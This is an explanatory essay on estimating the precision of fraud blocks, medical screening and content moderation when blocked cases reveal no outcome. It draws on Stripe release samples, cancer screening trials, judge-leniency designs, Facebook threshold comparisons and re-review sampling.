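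The company can overdo this. A fraud released with probability p adds (1 − p) / p to the variance of the estimated total, which is 19 at a release rate of 5% and 9,999 at one in 10,000. When Stripe tracked precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window, the figures jumped about because single payments with enormous weights were entering or leaving the window. Among 100,000 flagged payments, one with a weight of 10,000 counts for a tenth of the total. Manapat suggests measuring how unstable an estimate is by bootstrapping, which means drawing rows from the table at random with replacement, recalculating the estimate, and repeating this perhaps a thousand times to see how much the results vary.

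Calculating the error margins this way also assumes that payments are independent, which they aren't. A thief whose card fails will try again. If each attempt has a separate 5% chance of release, a thief who tries ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one payment through. Manapat's solution is to make one random draw for the whole checkout session and release or block every attempt in it accordingly.

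### What payment firms publish now

In the eight years since Manapat's talk, payment firms have mostly published figures on wrongful declines without describing their methods. *How we built it*, an engineering post from about 2023, reported that Stripe's fraud system, Radar, wrongly blocked 0.1% of legitimate payments. The current figure, in Stripe's *Optimizing payments at scale*, is below 0.05%. Stripe doesn't explain how it measured either figure, so readers can't tell whether it still uses release samples.

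Both figures are false positive rates, which look small because fraud is rare. According to the engineering post, about one payment in 1,000 was fraudulent. Even if Radar caught every fraud, only half of its blocks would be correct at the 2023 false positive rate, and about two-thirds at a false positive rate of 0.05%.

The newer figure may also have improved because blocking is no longer the only response. Radar now chooses among several interventions, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop bots) or a 3-D Secure identity check, by estimating which will bring the most profit. A genuine customer who gives up during an identity check loses the purchase without being blocked. Stripe acknowledges that many American card issuers have low completion rates for these checks.

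Stripe treats this choice as a "contextual bandit" problem. Such methods sometimes take an action that looks worse to learn what happens, which is also the idea behind a release sample. Stripe does not say whether Radar ever uses this approach to let through payments it would otherwise block.

Stripe's *Payment fraud detection* says that false positives are hard to measure precisely and suggests that shops check their decline records and customer service reports. It also recommends trying any new threshold on a sample of payments first. If the new threshold is looser and the sample is random, this trial serves as a release sample for payments that score between the two thresholds.

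Buyers of fraud software get similarly limited help. Stripe's *Fraud prevention and risk management vendor RFP template*, a questionnaire for companies choosing a supplier, tells them to insist on false positive rates from production and to ask for "the number, not a description of how you minimize false positives". But a supplier could derive that number from a release sample, from analysts' opinions or from the few customers who complained, and the resulting rates could differ widely.

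It is easier to show that a system's accuracy has changed than to measure the accuracy itself. Bakouch's *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* reports that customised models detect at least 15% more fraud for early adopters with no increase in false positives. Stripe could establish that with a randomised comparison of the old and new models, without letting any flagged payments through, but Bakouch doesn't mention whether it did.

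Merchants' own estimates are far higher than Stripe's. Mattei and Inhofe's survey found an average false decline rate of 1.51% of online sales. They also forecast that false declines would cost nearly $265 billion by 2027, but they got this figure by applying the 1.51% rate to the $17.5 trillion in online sales they expect that year, so any error in the survey answers carries over to the forecast. Signifyd, which sells fraud protection, cites a 2026 survey in which two-thirds of merchants put their false declines between 2% and 10% of orders. Larger merchants reported lower rates than smaller ones in one survey and higher rates in the other.

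The 2026 survey comes from the Merchant Risk Council, a trade body, and the card network Visa. Visa's *Fraud and risk* summarizes the results as false positives rising while fraud declines. The decline was in the share of merchants who had encountered each type of fraud, according to Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026). The average share of orders that merchants counted as fraudulent, however, rose from 3.0% to 3.5%.

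Some of the gap between 0.05% and 10% is probably real, because merchants add their own rules and the cardholder's bank can refuse a payment that Stripe allowed. But a merchant that hasn't let a sample of flagged payments through has little basis for choosing a number in that range.

### Prostate cancer: fifteen years to see the excess

Medical researchers have studied this problem longest. When screening finds a tumour, doctors usually treat or monitor it, and treatment removes the evidence of how the tumour would have developed if nobody had found it. Some tumours grow so slowly that the patient would have died of something else before the tumour caused harm. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis. Re-examining the tissue can't correct the mistake, because the tumour really is cancer. The mistake is about the harm it would have caused, as when a post is correctly found to have broken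 the rules but would have hurt nobody.

*Evaluating the Impact of Age on Prostate Cancer Overdiagnosis* (Brentnall, Rebolj and colleagues, 2026) describes how a release sample would work in prostate cancer screening. Researchers would test men, hide the results from them, and count how many of those with a tumour died without ever receiving a diagnosis. The paper dismisses this as unethical and impractical.

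Researchers can randomise the screening itself. The British CAP trial did this between 2001 and 2007. Family doctors' practices with about 196,000 men invited them for a single PSA test (a blood test for signs of prostate cancer), while practices with about 219,000 men did not. The test led to cancer diagnoses in 2,249 men, 1.19% of those analysed in the invited group.

If all those tumours would eventually have caused symptoms, the share of uninvited men diagnosed should in time match the share of invited men. Any excess that remains in the invited group is overdiagnosis. After 15 years, 7.08% of the invited men and 6.94% of the uninvited men had been diagnosed. Dividing the difference of 0.14 percentage points by the 1.19% whose cancer the test had found gives an excess of 11.7%, or about 260 of the 2,249 men diagnosed through the test.

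The result depends heavily on the length of follow-up. The excess fell from about 80% after five years to 40% after ten, so an evaluator who stopped early would have mistaken most of the early diagnoses for needless ones. It may still be shrinking at 15 years. Age matters too, because older men are more likely to die of something else before a tumour causes trouble. Brentnall and colleagues combined the trial with English death rates to estimate the chance that a cancer found by screening would otherwise have stayed undiagnosed for 15 years. The chance is 16% for a man screened at 50 and 58% for a man screened at 80.

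The trial had more than 400,000 participants, but the 95% confidence interval for the 11.7% estimate still runs from 0 to 26.7%. The interval is wide because the trial compares everyone in one group with everyone in the other, although the test found cancer in only about one invited man in 84. Ordinary diagnoses in both groups also make the difference harder to detect. If researchers could have observed directly what happened to the 2,249 tumours, the margin of error would have been about 1.3 percentage points. The difference in precision shows how much information is lost when flagged cases cannot be released.

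The invited and uninvited groups also differed less in testing than their labels suggest. Only about a third of the invited men took the PSA test, and an estimated 10 to 15% of the uninvited men had one anyway within ten years. Brentnall and colleagues calculate that in an extreme case this could have hidden enough overdiagnosis that the true figure was about 20%.

### A trial of AI in breast screening

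A large Swedish trial of AI in cancer screening addressed a different question, how AI-supported reading of breast scans compares with standard reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, the standard method. In the other, AI software assigned each scan to one radiologist or two and marked suspicious areas for them.

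The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, the misses that a screening programme can see. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear scan and before the next round of screening, or within two years of the last round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore shows that AI is not worse by more than the researchers' preset limit of 20%, but not that it reduces interval cancers.

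Sensitivity, the medical name for recall, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so about 1.5% of women without cancer had a suspicious reading. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening also found more cancers with AI, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 without it. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI.

None of this measures overdiagnosis, because both groups had screening. If some of the tumours that mammography finds are harmless, both groups include women with needless diagnoses, and there is no unscreened group to compare them with. *Breast cancer incidence and overdiagnosis in Catalonia (Spain)* cites a review of eight earlier mammography trials that shows the same effect. The screened group still had extra cancers many years later in trials where the control group was never offered screening.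 When researchers did offer it to the control group, the reviewers found no evidence of overdiagnosis, presumably because both groups then had some.

Higher sensitivity doesn't show that AI finds more harmful cancers either. Sensitivity in the trial is the number of cancers found by screening divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers, which with AI is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5%. Harmless tumours found by screening count as successes, so software that found more of them and nothing else would still raise this figure.

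The expert panel interprets the additional cancers as a sign of real benefit "rather than overdiagnosis", because most of them were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is reasonable evidence that AI does not mainly find trivial abnormalities, but slow-growing, harmless tumours would also be small and would not have spread. The results are consistent with both interpretations. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The other 1.2 per 1,000 might have been found at the next screening, years later or never.

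Longer follow-up would help separate these possibilities. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) quotes an outside radiologist who lists the missing long-term outcomes among the trial's limits, along with its reliance on one country and one AI system. If both groups had identical screening from now on and the standard group never caught up in cancers diagnosed, the remaining gap would show how much overdiagnosis AI adds. It would not show how much overdiagnosis mammography causes with either method, just as comparing two live fraud models shows the difference between their error rates but not the rates themselves.

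### The people harmed by a release

A release sample harms people the system would have protected. Each of the 4,000 frauds Stripe released involves a cardholder who has to dispute a charge and a shop that usually bears the loss. The shop hasn't agreed to take part in an experiment, and the benefits go to the payment company and future customers. A company can fairly easily repay a shop from its research budget, but it can do little for someone whose released payment was the last instalment of a scam that took their savings and their trust in other people.

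Blocking also harms customers whose payments are genuine. In the example, the model wrongly refuses 20,000 such payments, but unless the company releases a sample of flagged payments, it can't tell whether the number is 20,000 or 90,000. If the sample leads the company to loosen a threshold that was too strict, the customers it stops refusing may gain more than the released frauds cost. This defence of releasing flagged payments works for small refundable sums, but it gets weaker as the harm gets harder to repair and fails if the company never acts on what it learns.

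Trials like CAP avoid part of the objection, because nobody knew which of the uninvited men had cancer. A bank could copy this by leaving a random 5% of all payments unscreened. In the million-payment example, those 50,000 payments would contain about 4,500 frauds, 4,000 of which the model would have flagged. The experiment would therefore harm the same number of people as before, but the bank wouldn't know who they were when it let the payments through.

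The bank's estimate would also be less certain. The unscreened payments would have a fraud rate of 9%, against 1% for the rest, and from the difference the bank could infer a precision of 80%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points instead of 1.1. It is debatable whether letting fraud through unscreened is better than letting it through despite a flag, since the bank chose not to screen those payments.

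In some areas the law forbids experiments that let flagged cases through. A bank can't pay someone on a sanctions list to test its screening, and a social network can't leave suspected images of child abuse online as a control group. Tocker, writing from experience at Meta, notes that product or regulatory constraints often rule out control groups in financial screening.

Tocker instead predicts the fraud rate among blocked payments from allowed payments with similar risk scores. A test of this approach used a public set of 284,807 card payments with known outcomes. Tocker pretended to block the 100 that a simple model found riskiest, then compared the estimates with the actual fraud rate. The best method was off by 3.3 percentage points on average. Weighting by the estimated probability of being allowed was off by 8.8 points and did even worse in simulations, as expected when a fixed rule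 leaves no overlap between blocked and allowed payments.

An error of three points would be small enough for most audits. But the pretend model used only four pieces of information about each payment, so it probably allowed many frauds similar to the ones it blocked. A stronger model allows fewer, and without a release sample the operator can't check whether the estimate is still accurate.

Offenders may also learn to exploit releases. A thief who knows that one flagged attempt in 20 gets through will keep trying, and 45 independent attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of 90%. Making the random draw once per session instead of once per attempt helps, but a determined thief can start new sessions. Drawing once per card is safer because a blocked card stays blocked. At a release rate of 5%, someone with 1,000 stolen cards will still get about 50 payments through, but these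 are planned losses and are unlikely to make the other 950 failures worth the trouble.

### Caps, delays and extra checks

Operators can make releases less dangerous, but each safeguard reduces what they can learn. The simplest safeguard is a cap on losses. Manapat imagines a risk team that allows $10,000 a month for fraud it deliberately lets through, and a bank could also refuse to release any payment above, say, £200. The bank would then learn nothing from the sample about larger payments. These may well matter most, given that the replacement model in the BBVA test at first cost more than the old system because it missed large frauds.

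A company could also release flagged payments and reverse those that soon show signs of fraud. Stripe monitors payments after they go through, and if the same card or device turns up in a confirmed fraud elsewhere within hours, it can refund or reverse the charge before anyone disputes it. But most disputes take weeks to arrive, so this monitoring would miss many frauds. The outcome of a reversed payment is also unknown, and if the warning signs were misleading, reversing it is still a false positive, made a few hours later than a block would have been.

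Doctors use delay in a similar way when they monitor a low-risk prostate tumour instead of removing it. Brentnall and colleagues report that only about 8% of men with this diagnosis in England and Wales had radical treatment in 2021. Monitoring lets doctors see whether a tumour grows, but it causes some patients years of anxiety. Once doctors operate on a tumour that seems to be growing, they can no longer find out whether it would have done any harm.

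Delay works only when someone can still reverse the harm. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on Brazil's instant payment system Pix, describes a setting where this is barely possible. Pix transfers settle within seconds, and the paying bank can't recall them. After a fraud report, the receiving bank freezes whatever is left in the account, which may be nothing if the thief has already moved the money. A bank on a system like this can hold a payment only before sending it.

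An extra check gives customers a chance to prove a flag wrong, and most thieves fail it, but it doesn't show whether everyone who fails or gives up was correctly flagged. Suppose a bank sends 100 flagged payments to an identity check. Thirty customers pass, and two of those payments later prove fraudulent. The other 70 customers fail or give up. The bank now knows of 28 false positives and two correct flags, but the 70 could be thieves or annoyed customers who bought the item elsewhere, so precision could be anything from 2% to 72%. The check is still valuable in itself because it reduces the number of people wrongly refused.

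### Harms too rare to sample

When a harm is very rare and catastrophic, even an operator willing to risk it would learn little from the number of flagged cases it could release. Suppose a security agency keeps people off flights, and one in 100,000 of those it flags would have attacked the plane. If the agency let a random 1,000 of them board, there would be a 99% chance that none would attack. When a sample of n cases contains no harmful ones, the 95% upper limit for the true rate is about 3/n, which here is 0.3%, or one in 333.

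That result would still be informative about precision, because it would show that at least 99.7% of the flags were wrong. The agency could reply that it expected this, and that stopping one attacker justifies delaying many thousands of innocent people. To judge that reply, an auditor needs to know whether flagged people are more dangerous than everybody else. If one in 100 million ordinary passengers were an attacker, flagged passengers would be a thousand times as likely to be one. But the experiment could not distinguish this system from one that flagged people at random, since releasing 1,000 people flagged by either system would almost certainly lead to no attack.

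The agency would have to release about 300,000 flagged people to have a 95% chance of including even one attacker, and the evidence would be a destroyed plane. Where an agency searches flagged travellers instead of turning them away, evaluators can avoid such releases by comparing the results with those from searches of travellers picked at random. However, these searches mostly turn up drugs or false papers and very rarely a bomb.

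## Comparing similar cases that were treated differently

Operators often release some flagged cases without planning to. One analyst approves a payment that a colleague would refuse, and a comment that scores just under the removal threshold stays online while a nearly identical one that scores just over it is removed. Researchers can use these differences to learn about blocked cases without asking anyone to approve an experiment that lets harm through.

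### Strict judges and lenient judges

Researchers developed one such comparison for American bail decisions. When a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court later sees whether the defendant appears. Detaining a defendant, like refusing a payment, leaves no such outcome to check.

Suppose a courthouse assigns defendants by rota, and two judges with different habits each decide 1,000 cases. The numbers are invented.

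| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 900 |
| Released and missed court | 70 | 110 |
| Detained | 300 | 100 |

Because the rota works like a lottery, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would miss court if released. From the lenient judge's records, that number is between 110 (if everyone the judge detained would have turned up) and 210 (if none would). The strict judge released 70 such people, so between 40 and 140 of that judge's 300 detentions were correct, a precision of 13% to 47%. With the strict judge's records alone, the precision could have been anything from 0 to 100%.

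The comparison can't be used to assess the lenient judge's own 100 detentions, because no one more lenient handled similar cases. Arnold and colleagues addressed this problem in their study of New York bail decisions by extrapolating the pattern across judges to an imaginary judge who releases everybody. The extrapolation is fairly safe if the most lenient real judge releases 90% of defendants, but much less safe if that judge releases 40%.

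The lenient judge's 200 extra releases led to 40 extra missed court dates. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, then 80% of the defendants whom only the strict judge would detain would attend court if released. But if one judge is tougher on drug cases and the other on violence, the 200 is a net figure, and the 80% doesn't describe any actual group of defendants.

### Contraction

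*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called contraction, which uses the most lenient judge to test an algorithm that has never decided a case. With the numbers above, it works like this:

1. Take the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released. The court knows what all of them did.
2. Have the algorithm rank them by risk.
3. To imitate a judge who releases 70%, pretend to detain the 200 with the highest risk scores, in addition to the 100 whom the lenient judge really detained.
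4. Count the missed court dates among the remaining 700.
5. Compare the result with that of a human judge who released 70%.

If 50 of the 200 missed court, 60 missed dates remain, compared with 70 for the strict judge. The algorithm would have reduced missed dates by a seventh while detaining the same number of people.

The method can only shrink the group of people released, so it can't test an algorithm that would release 95%. It also leaves the lenient judge's 100 detentions in place. An algorithm working alone might have released some of those people and detained others instead, so the result describes the algorithm and the lenient judge working together. It matches the result the algorithm would produce alone only if the algorithm and the judge agree about who is most dangerous.

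Contraction also needs many cases decided by the same person. If two judges each had 1,000 defendants, a difference between counts of 60 and 70 could easily be chance. Each judge would need about 4,700 defendants for the same proportional difference to be statistically significant.

Ben-Michael and colleagues' bounds improve on this by using more than one reviewer. D'Amour explains the idea with loan officers. Suppose an algorithm would approve 800 of every 1,000 applicants, and each applicant is randomly assigned to one of two officers. Of the 800, the lenient officer approves 620, of whom 560 repay and 60 default. The strict officer approves 600, of whom 580 repay and 20 default.

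The lenient officer's results alone show that between 60 and 240 of the algorithm's 800 borrowers would default. The strict officer's results show that at least 580 would repay, which lowers the maximum to 220. This improvement is modest, and it occurs only if the strict officer approves some good borrowers whom the lenient one turns away.

### Do fraud analysts and moderators qualify?

These designs require that cases are randomly assigned to reviewers, that reviewers differ in strictness, and that releasing a case reveals whether it was harmful.

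A fraud team that gives each alert to the next free analyst assigns alerts almost at random, at least within a shift. This is less safe to assume across shifts. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, make this point about child-abuse hotlines, where staff on nights and weekends may take very different calls from their colleagues. An auditor can correct for this by comparing analysts who worked the same hours. It is harder to correct for a manager who sends difficult alerts to the most experienced analysts, unless the manager recorded which alerts seemed difficult.

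Moderators may differ less in strictness than judges do. Judges have wide discretion, but a company that trains its moderators on one detailed rulebook, and retrains those who depart from it, removes the variation an auditor could use. When a lenient moderator leaves a post up, there is also no later event, comparable to a chargeback or a missed court date, to show whether the decision was wrong. Someone would have to reread the post to decide whether it broke the rules, and they could just as well read the deleted posts.

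Fraud analysts are therefore the better candidates, but only for payments that reach them, not for those that software refuses without human review.

When the conditions hold, differences between reviewers can also help an operator train a better model. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the reviewer's identity as an "instrument", something that affects which outcomes become known but not the outcomes themselves. The experiment used loan records with complete outcomes. It randomly assigned each application to one of ten simulated bank officers and hid some outcomes according to the officers' decisions. Models that accounted for the officer did better than a model trained only on the visible outcomes, and their advantage grew as the selection bias increased. Because the experiment assigned officers at random, it doesn't show whether a real bank's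 assignments would be random enough.

### Facebook comments on either side of a threshold

A fully automatic system has no lenient reviewers, but auditors can instead compare cases just above and just below its threshold. If Facebook deletes comments that score above 0.90, a comment at 0.901 is probably very similar to one at 0.899, but only the first is deleted. Comparing what happens after each is called a regression discontinuity design.

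*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used this design to study the classifier that enforces Facebook's rules on violence and incitement. Cheng worked at Meta, which owns Facebook. The data covered 412 million public comments in English that adult American users made on 1.5 million posts between June and August 2022.

The classifier gives every comment a score from 0 to 1. Facebook hides a comment that scores above one threshold, so other people see it only if they change their settings to show all comments. It deletes a comment that scores above a second, higher threshold and warns the author. If the author has a recent violation, Facebook also blocks them from posting for a day.

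The researchers found the first comment in each thread, and the first by each user, that scored within 0.05 of a threshold. They gave more weight to comments closer to the threshold, then counted the later comments and how many of those Facebook hid or deleted.

The threshold isn't perfectly sharp. Facebook deletes some comments below it because users report them, and other systems exempt some comments above it. The researchers therefore divided one jump by another:

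effect of deletion = (jump in the later outcome at the threshold) / (jump in the share of comments deleted at the threshold)

If, for example, the share of comments deleted rises from 20% to 70% at the threshold and later violations fall by 0.05 per user, the estimated effect of a deletion is 0.05 / 0.5, or 0.1 fewer violations. This estimate applies only to comments that Facebook deleted because they crossed the threshold, not to those it would have deleted or left up anyway.

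The main results for deletion were as follows.

| | Average just below the threshold | Effect of deletion (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Later comments hidden or deleted, short threads | 1.5 | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) |
| All later comments, short threads | 27.7 | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) |
| Comments hidden or deleted in the next 7 days, first-time offenders | 0.23 | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
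| All comments and posts in the next 7 days, first-time offenders | 13 | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) |

In short threads, those with 20 or fewer comments before the one in question, deletion reduced later violations almost as much when the researchers left out the original commenter, which suggests that deleting one comment also kept other people from breaking the rules. In longer threads, deletion had no significant effect, but there were fewer of these threads and the estimates were very imprecise.

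The design passed the usual checks. Scores did not bunch just below the threshold, as they would if users were rewording their comments to stay under it. Prior activity and violations also did not differ significantly between comments on either side of the threshold.

Hiding comments had no significant effect on anything the researchers measured. The estimate for short threads uses about 870,000 threads, and its confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than about 0.1 violations per thread.

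### What the Facebook results say about harm

Much of the drop in violations in short threads comes from people commenting less. Deletion cut later comments by roughly half and violations by roughly 60%. If violations had fallen only in proportion to comments, they would have dropped by about 0.7 per thread, which is three-quarters of the total effect. These figures are rough because the averages cover all threads just below the threshold, while the effects apply only to threads where crossing it changed whether a comment was deleted.

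There is better evidence that individual users changed their behaviour. After 28 days, first-time offenders were commenting about as much as they would have otherwise, but Facebook was still hiding or deleting 0.19 fewer comments per user. For repeat offenders, the reduction was 0.28. The researchers conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules without deterring them from commenting.

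Another possible explanation is that some users learned to phrase threats in ways the classifier misses. They would look like users who had stopped making threats, because the study counts a violation only when Facebook hides or deletes a comment. The check for bunching doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the scores of the first comments, not what users wrote after a warning.

The results also don't show whether the deletions were correct. Someone who loses a harmless comment and gets a warning may become more careful too, so a false positive could produce the same fall in later violations as a correct flag. The study did not measure how the deleted comments would have affected readers, which is the harm the policy on violence is mainly meant to prevent.

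The estimates apply only near the threshold, because only there did similar comments receive different treatment. An explicit death threat that scores 0.99 has no similar comment that stayed up to compare it with. Deleting it might prevent far more harm than deleting a borderline insult, or it might have less effect if the author is determined to continue. An operator can use the estimates directly to decide whether to move the threshold slightly, but they are weak evidence about what would happen if Facebook switched the classifier off.

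Facebook hides most comments that score just below the deletion threshold, so comparing comments on either side of it mostly compares deletion with hiding. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues therefore think they may have underestimated the effect of deletion compared with doing nothing.

Human moderators take an unpredictable amount of time to reach a bad comment. Researchers studying the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView used those delays to estimate the effect of removing comments, and found fewer violations after removals, as on Facebook. Automated systems act as soon as a comment appears, so they leave no delays to study.

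### Meta's virtual control group

When blocked cases have no comparable cases from a lenient reviewer or just below a threshold, an auditor can still try the virtual control group, Tocker's method of estimating fraud among blocked payments from similar allowed ones. The main version has four steps:

1. Use the allowed payments, whose outcomes are known, to fit a model that predicts fraud from the recorded features.
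2. Use that model to give every blocked payment a predicted risk of fraud.
3. For each blocked payment, find the ten allowed payments with the closest predicted risk. The same allowed payment can serve as a match many times.
4. Average the outcomes of the matches. The result is an estimate of the share of blocked payments that were fraudulent, or the system's precision.

A simpler version skips the matching and averages the predictions for the blocked payments. Both are cheap and let no fraud through.

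Tocker tested the methods on simulated data, where the true answer is known. Each case had three characteristics, and a fixed rule decided which cases to block. When the model had the right form, the average error over 1,000 simulated sets of 10,000 cases was 1.7 percentage points for the simple version and 2.1 for matching. The errors rose to 3.6 and 3.8 points when Tocker made the true risk depend on the square of one characteristic while the model still assumed a straight-line relationship.

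Increasing the data from 10,000 to 100,000 cases reduced the simple version's error only from 3.6 to 2.9 points. If chance were the only source of error, the error would have fallen by about two-thirds. The remaining error comes from the model having the wrong shape, which adding more payments to the data can't fix.

The confidence intervals were also unreliable when the model was wrong. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. The intervals for the two versions did so 92 to 94% of the time with the right model, but only 72 to 76% of the time with the wrong one. Tocker calculated them by bootstrapping, which doesn't account for an error that pushes every sample in the same direction.

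One alternative, which matched payments on their probability of being blocked instead of their risk of fraud, did keep its coverage at 94% with the wrong model. But its average error was about 45 percentage points, and its intervals covered the truth because they were so wide that they are useless for an audit.

On real card payments, the intervals contained the true value 95 to 100% of the time. For this test, Tocker drew samples with 100 frauds among 1,000 payments and added a random number to each risk score before deciding which payments to block. Some risky payments were therefore allowed through by chance, which gave the blocked ones good matches. A bank with a fixed threshold wouldn't have those matches, so the intervals may be less reliable there.

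The published error figures for the card data also contain a mistake. For four of the six methods, the root-mean-square error is smaller than the mean absolute error, which is mathematically impossible. Matching with ten neighbours, the best-performing method, isn't one of the four, but I would want the calculation repeated before a regulator relied on it.

 

### Why the riskiest payments have the fewest matches

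Suppose a bank blocks every payment that scores above 80, and an auditor compares each blocked payment with the ten allowed payments whose scores are closest to its own. Every blocked payment, whether it scored 81 or 99, is then matched with the same ten payments, those that scored closest to 80. If one of the ten was fraudulent, the auditor will estimate that 10% of the blocked payments were too, even if the true figure at a score of 99 is 90%.

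Tocker's simulations avoided this because the blocking rule and the true risk gave different weights to the three characteristics. The rule could block one payment and allow another that was just as risky, so the allowed payment could serve as a comparison for the blocked one. Such pairs become rarer as a bank's model improves, so the virtual control group works better for crude rules than for accurate models. It may suit an audit of one rule among many, such as a block on payments from a particular country, because payments from elsewhere can have a similar risk.

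The simpler version, which averages predictions, always produces an estimate for the riskiest payments, but it does so by extending a curve fitted to safer payments. There are no outcomes above the threshold to check the curve against.

### Asking experts what would have happened

Experts can offer a judgement even when a case has no match. The most detailed example comes from intensive care. When doctors withdraw life support from a comatose patient after a cardiac arrest, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether they would have woken up. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients who were comatose after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, or 57%, the outcome under continued treatment was unknown because doctors had limited treatment or because something else, such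 as organ failure, had intervened.

When patients die after doctors stop treatment, developers of prediction models have often counted the deaths as proof that the patients could not have recovered. A model trained that way largely learns to predict when doctors stop treatment. If doctors then rely on its predictions, more such patients will die without anyone finding out whether they could have recovered. Banks make the same mistake when they label every blocked payment as fraud.

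In earlier clinical research, three to five experts independently reviewed each of the 1,429 cases. They read an anonymous summary and estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. They chose from seven categories, ranging from no chance to more likely than not.

Shen and colleagues scored prediction models separately on patients with known outcomes and on agreement with the experts about the remaining patients. Models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well could give quite different probabilities for the others. Training their own model to agree more closely with the experts generally made it less accurate on known outcomes. A hospital that tested the models only on known outcomes would not have seen how much they differed on the other patients.

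The researchers don't treat the experts' estimates as the truth. Experts can disagree, but they can also share a bias, because they learn from patients they have seen. If doctors nearly always withdraw treatment from a certain kind of patient, few experts will have seen one recover, and they may all be too pessimistic. A fraud analyst whose bank has always refused payments from a particular country is in a similar position. An auditor could test experts on cases with known outcomes, but good results would not prove that they are right about the cases that nobody lets through.

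Asking several experts about every case is also expensive. De-Arteaga and her co-authors instead look for agreement in decisions that experts have already made. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* tests an early version of this method on the first referral for each of 47,305 children reported to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Here outcomes are missing when staff don't act, rather than when they do, because staff learn little about a child they don't investigate. The method treats a case as low-risk if staff would almost certainly have decided not to investigate it. Few cases in the real data qualified, so adding them made no difference to the model's overall accuracy.

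Because usually only one person decides each case, the 2021 version trains a model to predict the staff's decisions, then calculates how much each person's past decisions influenced each prediction. If the model is confident and many people's decisions influenced the prediction, De-Arteaga and colleagues infer that the staff would agree. They acknowledge that the records alone can't rule out a shared bias. As a partial check, they suggest comparing the resulting decisions across demographic groups, though this comparison could neither prove bias nor rule it out.

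## Judging a random sample of past decisions again

Experts can judge more reliably when what they are judging still exists, as a deleted post usually does. If a company has reviewers reread a random sample of the posts it removed, the share they find broke the rules estimates the precision of its removals. The posts stay offline during the review, so this method, unlike releasing a sample, exposes no users to harm.

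### Drawing the sample and hiding the verdict

The sample has to come from the full log of removals. Posts whose authors complained are easier to find, but people who complain may have better cases, or more patience, than people who don't.

The second reviewer shouldn't know the first verdict, because someone who knows that the system removed a post may look for the reason. If the queue contains only removed posts, the reviewer can guess the verdict even when it's hidden. The company can prevent this by mixing in posts that stayed up.

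Reviewers also make mistakes, and when precision is high, those mistakes mostly push the estimate down. Suppose 950 of 1,000 removals were correct, and a reviewer misjudges 5% of both the correct and the wrong removals. The reviewer will mark about 48 correct removals as wrong and about 3 wrong removals as correct. Measured precision is then 90.5% instead of 95%, so the system seems to make nearly twice as many mistakes as it does.

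Adding a second reviewer, and a third to break ties, cuts the share of wrong final labels from 5% to 0.7% if the three make their mistakes independently. Measured precision rises to 94.3%. The first two reviewers would disagree about 9.5% of posts, a figure worth publishing because an auditor could use it to calculate the 5% error rate.

Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a procedure like this for Facebook and Instagram. Labellers judge a sample of the content Meta acted against, a second person may judge it too, and a third settles disagreements. Meta doesn't report the disagreement rate, the sample size, or whether labellers know the original decision.

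### How many posts to review

The margin of error works as it does for a release sample. To estimate a precision p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, the company needs to review

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

removals. For a precision of about 90%, this gives:

| Margin of error | Removals to review |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 140 |
| 3 points | 385 |
| 2 points | 865 |
| 1 point | 3,460 |
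| 0.5 points | 13,830 |

The sample size needed hardly depends on how many posts the platform removes, as long as that number is much larger than the sample. A company that deletes a hundred million posts can check its overall precision by judging a random few thousand of them again.

That sample would reveal little about a small language. If 0.5% of removals are in Maltese, a random 3,460 will include about 17 of them, and the margin of error for Maltese alone is roughly 14 points. Precision in Maltese could be 60% instead of 90%, and the platform's overall figure would fall by only 0.15 points. To estimate precision in Maltese to within 3 points, the company would have to review about 385 Maltese removals, drawn separately. It can then calculate a global figure by weighting each language's result by that language's share of all removals. Rare categories of violation need separate samples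 for the same reason.

Judging a sample again also requires people who can read the posts. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, 2026), a Danish government study of platforms' reports to the EU, counts 2,961 Spanish-speaking moderators at Facebook and Instagram together, but only three who speak Estonian, two who speak Latvian and one who speaks Maltese. Unless Meta has other labellers who read Maltese, it can't have a second person check a Maltese decision or a third settle a disagreement. Meta says it samples several languages and is still expanding coverage.

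### Meta's one in ten and one in a thousand

In 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook asked it to publish precision and recall, and Facebook gave a non-committal reply, according to DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. The experts thought reversals on appeal shouldn't be the only public measure of accuracy.

Meta first published a global precision figure six years later, in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content people produced.

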